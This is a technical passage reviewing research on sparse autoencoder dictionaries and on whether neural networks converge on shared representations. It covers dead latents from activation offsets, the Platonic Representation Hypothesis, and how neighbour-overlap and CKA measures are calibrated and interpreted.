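Whether this happens in real SAEs depends on the shape of their manifolds. ReLU SAEs kept improving up to 10,000 latents on spheres of six to eight dimensions where every point was the same distance from the origin, and $b$ was about 0.05. When that distance varied, they stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic, since a concept can be present more or less strongly. This result is their best argument that manifolds may not absorb many latents in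 practice.

The argument may not apply to every SAE design. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent has a flat boundary, which can cut a small cap off a sphere but can't select the same range of angles at every activation length. TopK divides activations by angle, so it might still cover a manifold in fine detail when lengths vary, but the experiment tested only ReLU and JumpReLU. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs cover manifolds partly piece by piece, rather than only with a compact group of directions.

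Estimating $a$ is also hard. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they were active, and found that the frequencies fell with rank at exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. They infer that $a$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is $-(1+a)$, which would make $a$ negative and put the SAEs in the harmless case. They also warn that latents may not correspond one-to-one with features.

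If many latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions would be close together. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found only between 10 and 100 latents that had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours were never active. A larger share of latents had very close neighbours in an SAE for the image classifier Inception-v1, though some of these may simply be duplicates.

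Suppose two hosts have the same concepts, but one represents months on a circle of fixed radius and the other lets the radius vary. An SAE might use dozens of latents for months in the first host and four in the second, which would leave more latents for rare concepts in the second. Rare concepts missing from the first dictionary would then look like a difference between the hosts.

### Activations with a large offset

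Some latents never activate on any input. These dead latents leave the SAE with a smaller usable dictionary than its nominal size. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on very different networks. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

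They traced most of the difference to the average activation. In some networks, a few entries of the activation are large and nearly constant on every input. This differs from the massive activations discussed earlier, which appear only on certain tokens. If $\mu$ is the mean activation and $w_i$ is a latent's encoder direction, its score before training is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

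The first term, $w_i \cdot \mu$, is the same for every input, and only the second term depends on the input. If $w_i \cdot \mu$ is strongly negative, the latent can never become active. If it is strongly positive, the latent is active on almost every input and takes up one of the $k$ places available under TopK.

Simon and colleagues measure the size of the offset by

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

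where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry. For random encoder directions and roughly Gaussian activations, the expected share of latents with a negative score on all of 100,000 inputs is $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a TopK SAE, a latent must also outrank most of the others, so the share of dead latents is higher, at about $\Phi(t_k - 4.26/\gamma)$. With 64 of 8,192 latents active, $t_k$ is about 2.42. The formulas give these shares:

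| $\gamma$ | Score negative on every input | Dead in the TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and 98% of the latents in its sparse autoencoder were dead before training, as the formula predicts. For ESM3, a protein language model with a $\gamma$ of about 8 at its middle layer, 83% were dead, which is fewer than predicted. Simon and colleagues found that extreme inputs can activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

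Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.89 for TopK selection and 0.82 for scores that were always negative. These models are much more varied than those in the Gemma study, but they differ in training data and task as well as architecture, so the correlation doesn't identify architecture as the cause of large offsets. The share of dead latents also varied from 20% to 80% between layers of ESM3 alone.

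Training can revive dead latents, but takes longer when the offset is large. A latent whose score is always negative receives no training signal, so it can recover only if the SAE's bias learns to subtract the mean. On artificial activations with $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias learned about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had learned only 50% to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead. When Simon and colleagues kept the bias fixed, the latents with negative scores never recovered.

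Subtracting the mean activation before training lowered the initial share of dead latents from 83% to almost zero for ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. It also changed which concepts the SAEs found. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a closely matching latent in an SAE for ESM3.

| Latents | Without subtracting the mean | After subtracting the mean |
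|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest SAE with the mean subtracted found more concepts than the largest SAE without the mean subtracted. The mean is the same for every input, so subtracting it removes no information about how inputs differ. A researcher who used the same SAE settings on GPT-2 and ESM3 could therefore mistakenly conclude that ESM3 has fewer concepts, when the SAE had failed to use most of its dictionary.

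An offset can also make the reconstruction look better than it is. Explained variance measures the error relative to the variation around the mean, while Zaher and colleagues divide the error by the activation's squared length, which includes the mean. If $\gamma = 2$, the squared length is on average five times the variance, so an SAE that leaves 30% of the variance unexplained has an error of about 6% on their measure. Multiplying all of a layer's errors by a constant changes the floor but not $\alpha$. Different offsets could therefore explain some of the differences in error and floor between Gemma's layers.

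Subtracting the mean still left many latents dead for Evo1, a model trained on genomes. At its middle layer, 73% were dead before training and about 58% after it. Only 4 of the activation's 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance, so latents pointing in other directions almost never ranked among the top $k$. An SAE could explain nearly all of the variance here with a few live latents, so high explained variance would not mean that it had found many concepts.

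Simon and colleagues eliminated these dead latents by whitening the activations, which rescales them to have equal variance in every direction. But whitening stretches some directions more than others, which changes which errors add most to the SAE's loss. Two hosts could therefore appear to share more or fewer concepts depending on whether researchers whiten their activations first.

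## The dispute over whether networks agree on neighbours or on distances

Researchers can also compare two networks without SAEs by checking whether inputs that are close together in one are close together in the other. This avoids dead latents and differences between SAE training runs. The best-known results of this kind come from vision and language models, and four papers from 2026 disagree about what those results mean.

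### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they grow larger and learn more tasks. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and the networks reconstruct the objects. Quanta Magazine (2026) traces the project to early 2023, when larger models were clearly getting better at many tasks but nobody knew why.

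One experiment compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and datasets. Models that did well on many visual tasks represented photographs in similar ways, while weaker models varied more. Another experiment gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then measured whether images close together in a vision model had captions close together in a language model. This agreement rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text.

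Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. Few representations work well for many tasks, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised case, for networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. In the best solution, the inner product of two activations is

$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a, x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + \text{constant}$$

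Here $P(x_a, x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together. If each event in the world produces exactly one image and one caption, two images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A vision network and a language network would then have the same inner products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels when one computes distances, so all the distances would be the same.

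Real images and captions don't correspond so neatly. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions raised the agreement, but the highest score between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement. Also, the proof predicts equal distances, but the main experiments measured only whether the networks agree on neighbours.

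### Neighbours and distances on five points

The score in those experiments was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input $i$, one lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network, calls the two lists $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and averages the share they have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the inner products between all pairs of inputs. After subtracting each network's mean activation, one puts these inner products in two tables, $K_A$ and $K_B$, and calculates

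$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_A K_B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(K_A^2)\,\mathrm{Tr}(K_B^2)}}$$

Suppose two networks each place five inputs on a line:

| Input | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the first network | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Position in the second network | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 17 |

In both networks, a and b are each other's nearest neighbours, as are c and d, and the nearest neighbour of e is d. The overlap for $k = 1$ is therefore 1, the maximum. But the distances are very different. The gap between b and c is 9 in the first network and 2 in the second, while the gap between d and e is 2 in the first and 13 in the second.

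For activations on a line, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of positions. Subtracting the means, 7 and 5, gives (−7, −6, 3, 4, 6) and (−5, −4, −2, −1, 12), so

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{121^2}{146 \times 190} \approx 0.53$$

The overlap also depends on $k$. With $k = 2$, the neighbours of c are d and e in the first network but d and b in the second. Input d also has e as a neighbour only in the first network and b only in the second. These two differences lower the overlap to 0.8.

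### Correcting for width and depth

A raw similarity score is hard to interpret without the score of two unrelated networks for comparison. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that this chance score rises with network size for many measures, including CKA. Larger networks can therefore look more alike even if they have nothing in common.

One cause is width. Shuffling the pairs, so that each image goes with a random caption, gives an average CKA of

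$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{n-1}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the effective numbers of directions in which the two networks' activations vary. For unrelated Gaussian activations with $d$ dimensions, this comes to about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is about 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations usually vary along fewer directions, which lowers these figures.

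The chance level for neighbour overlap is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. Huh and colleagues used $k = 10$ and 1,024 image–caption pairs, so chance was about 0.01. Their highest score was about 16 times that, but the two networks still shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours.

Depth is the other cause, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, and so more chances of a high score. The same applies to the search for matches to Pythia's latents across Mamba's 24 layers.

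Gröger and colleagues correct for both as follows:

1. Calculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $s$.
2. Shuffle the image–caption pairs, in the same way at every layer, and again keep the highest score. Repeat this many times.
3. Find the threshold $c$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed, and calculate

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\ 0\right)$$

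On random data, raw scores rose with width and depth, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. The comparison of language and vision models was then repeated on 204 pairs. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, based on Procrustes alignment, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85.

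Agreement on neighbours did not extend to distances. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They describe it as a refinement, because networks with equal distances must also have the same neighbours.

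The simulations with random data are strong evidence that raw CKA scores are not comparable across networks of different sizes. The evidence against global convergence is weaker, because a correlation of 0.45 is still positive and depends on how well the calibration separates chance from real similarity.

### Separating scale from exactness

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, point out that either difference could explain why only neighbour overlap kept its trend. They separated the two with four measures:

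| | Which inputs are linked | Links weighted by agreement on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Neighbour overlap | Weighted neighbour overlap |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Weighted spanning-tree overlap |

A minimum spanning tree connects all $n$ inputs using $n-1$ links with the smallest possible total length. The overlap is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. In the five-point example, both trees link a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e, so the overlap is 1 even though the lengths differ.

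The weighted measures first divide each network's distances by a typical large distance, which removes differences in overall scale. If the two networks then give a shared link the lengths $\tilde d_A$ and $\tilde d_B$, its weight is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde d_A - \log \tilde d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau = 1$, 0.39 at $\tau = 0.1$ and less than 0.0001 at $\tau = 0.01$.

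After calibration, both unweighted measures were above chance for all 204 pairs of language and vision models, and both generally rose with model size. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. The table shows how the results changed as the test became stricter. "Share kept" is the average score as a fraction of the unweighted score, and "significant" is the share of pairs still above chance.

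| $\tau$ | Local: share kept | Global: share kept | Local: significant | Global: significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 100% | nearly the same as local |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.0001 | – | – | 89.7% | 40.2% |

Some of this decline is inevitable, because a smaller $\tau$ lowers the weight of any link whose lengths don't match exactly. The rise with model size also weakened at both scales, which is better evidence. The same pattern appeared with cosine similarities instead of distances, with distances adjusted for the local shape of the activations, and in 143 pairs of video and text models.

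The drop in score doesn't show how much the distances disagree. If all shared neighbours had the same mismatch, keeping 39.2% of the score at $\tau = 0.1$ would correspond to distances that differ by about 10%. Whether that is close agreement depends on how much neighbour distances vary. If most are within 10% of each other, even unrelated distances would match this well.

A significant result at a strict $\tau$ also does not show that distances agree. Shuffling the pairs removes most of the shared neighbours, so real pairs can score higher than shuffled ones only because they share more neighbours. A better baseline would keep the shared links and shuffle only their lengths.

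### Does the spanning tree measure global structure?

Most links in a minimum spanning tree are local. When no two distances are equal, the tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, because a tree missing one of these links could be shortened by swapping it in for a longer one. In the five-point example, three of the four links join nearest neighbours, and only the link from b to c connects two groups.

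In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared spanning trees for 136 pairs of language and vision models. Nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. They also made up 84% to 85% of each tree, so the high share follows mostly from how spanning trees work. Because these links are so common, a high spanning-tree overlap and its close correlation with neighbour overlap are weak evidence of global agreement.

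The bridges provide better evidence. Their overlap was above chance in 93% of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer, so the models do agree on some relations beyond nearest neighbours, as You and colleagues claimed. But it is unclear whether this agreement grows with model size. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the bridge overlap at the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.57 with size, which was not statistically significant.

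### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also dispute the evidence against global convergence. They object to calibrating the highest score over all pairs of layers, because the threshold then depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers that match best.

Suppose a small language model's highest CKA with a vision model is 0.60, and the threshold is 0.50. A larger model's highest CKA is 0.70, but its threshold is 0.65 because one of its layers varies in many directions. The calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the larger model now looks less similar to the vision model than the small one does. If the chance level at the larger model's best-matching layer is only 0.40, the calibration has subtracted far too much for that layer.

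They tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between model size and highest CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, reversed or weakened in the three families where the largest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It persisted in Pythia, where the raw score grew about four times as fast as the threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead chose a middle or last layer in advance, calibration didn't change the direction of the trend in any family.

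This shows that calibration can remove a trend even when the underlying representations stay the same, but it doesn't establish that networks converge globally. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The trend was predicted to disappear in Pythia, the only family with a confirmatory test, but it did not.

The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values and then scale each activation to length 1. With both steps, CKA and neighbour overlap at BLOOMZ's middle layers had rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84 with model size. Without the clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. So the trend in neighbour overlap can also reverse, even though it survived calibration. The large entries that affect SAE training may contribute to the reversal, but the experiment did not identify the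 cause.

### Agreement on the order of distances

CKA can be at chance level even when two networks rank all distances in the same order. For example, a third network with six dimensions could place each input from the five-point example 10 units along its own axis, with a sixth coordinate equal to a tenth of the input's position in the first network. Its distances would all be between 14.14 and 14.21, but in the same order as in the first network. Neighbour overlap would be 1 for every $k$, while CKA would be 0.51, compared with an average of 0.50 after shuffling.

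Differences in training objective could produce a milder version of this. In an idealised model, Shi and colleagues prove that two common contrastive objectives lead to the same order of distances. However, a squared distance $D$ under one objective becomes

$$2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right)$$

under the other, where $t$ is a setting of the first objective called the temperature. At $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73.

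Trained networks did not follow this pattern. Image networks trained with the two different objectives shared only 31% of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 72% and 64% for pairs trained with the same objective. For pairs of pretrained vision and language models, Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line between the two sets of squared distances. Allowing any increasing curve instead explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch. The order of the distances from smallest to largest therefore also differs between the models, so their geometries differ by more than a stretching of the distance scale.

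### How many inputs the neighbours come from

An input's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of a million candidates than in a set of a thousand. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that neighbour overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger sets unless $k$, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion to the size of the set. They concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

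Shi and colleagues found the same decline as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. With $k = 10$, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose from about 2 times chance to about 14 times. The decline was smaller between two vision models, and there was almost none between Pythia models trained from different seeds.

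Overlap was nearly stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Scores for $k = 100$ were within 4% of the scores for $k = 10$ on a set one-tenth the size. Shi and colleagues therefore attribute at least part of the collapse to testing at a finer scale. This is compatible with the view that vision and language models share mainly coarse structure, since they agree less on an input's closest neighbours than on a wider group.

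Neighbour agreement can still be useful in practice. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) reports that neighbour overlap correlates more strongly than CKA with how well models transfer to other tasks.

### What this implies for SAE dictionaries

The distances between inputs depend on both the code and the dictionary. Two networks could therefore agree on neighbours because they share a code, because they arrange their dictionary directions similarly, or both.

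Two networks that share a sparse code can have the same nearest neighbours even if they pack the features differently. Suppose each network stores the same sparse features along random directions, and this changes every squared distance between inputs by at most 10%. By Shi and colleagues' argument, an input must then have the same $k$ nearest neighbours in both networks if, in one of them, the squared distance to the next-nearest input is at least 1.5 times the squared distance to the $k$th. A gap this large is plausible at the edge of a group of inputs that share most of their features, but not between the tenth and eleventh neighbours within a group. Shi and colleagues therefore expect neighbour overlap to stay high for such groups even where superposition lowers CKA, though they have not tested this.

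Low neighbour overlap doesn't rule out shared concepts, because networks with heavy superposition can have identical codes but different neighbours. In the earlier toy networks with three features in two dimensions, the input with only feature 1 active is closest to the feature 3 input in network A and to the feature 2 input in network B.

High overlap doesn't guarantee matching dictionaries either. Any network's activations have perfect neighbour overlap and a CKA of 1 with themselves, yet the two SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained on one Pythia layer shared only 42% of their latents. Separately trained SAEs could divide the same activations differently even if the Platonic hypothesis were completely true. Shi and colleagues expect, by analogy with their results on linear autoencoders, that initialisation and regularisation affect individual SAE directions more than the subspaces those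 directions span.

The dispute also affects how researchers compare latents by the tokens that activate them most strongly. These tokens are like a list of nearest neighbours, because they depend only on the order of the activations. Two latents can have the same top ten tokens but a low correlation if their activation strengths differ. If researchers keep the list at ten tokens but use more text, the overlap can fall even though the latents haven't changed.
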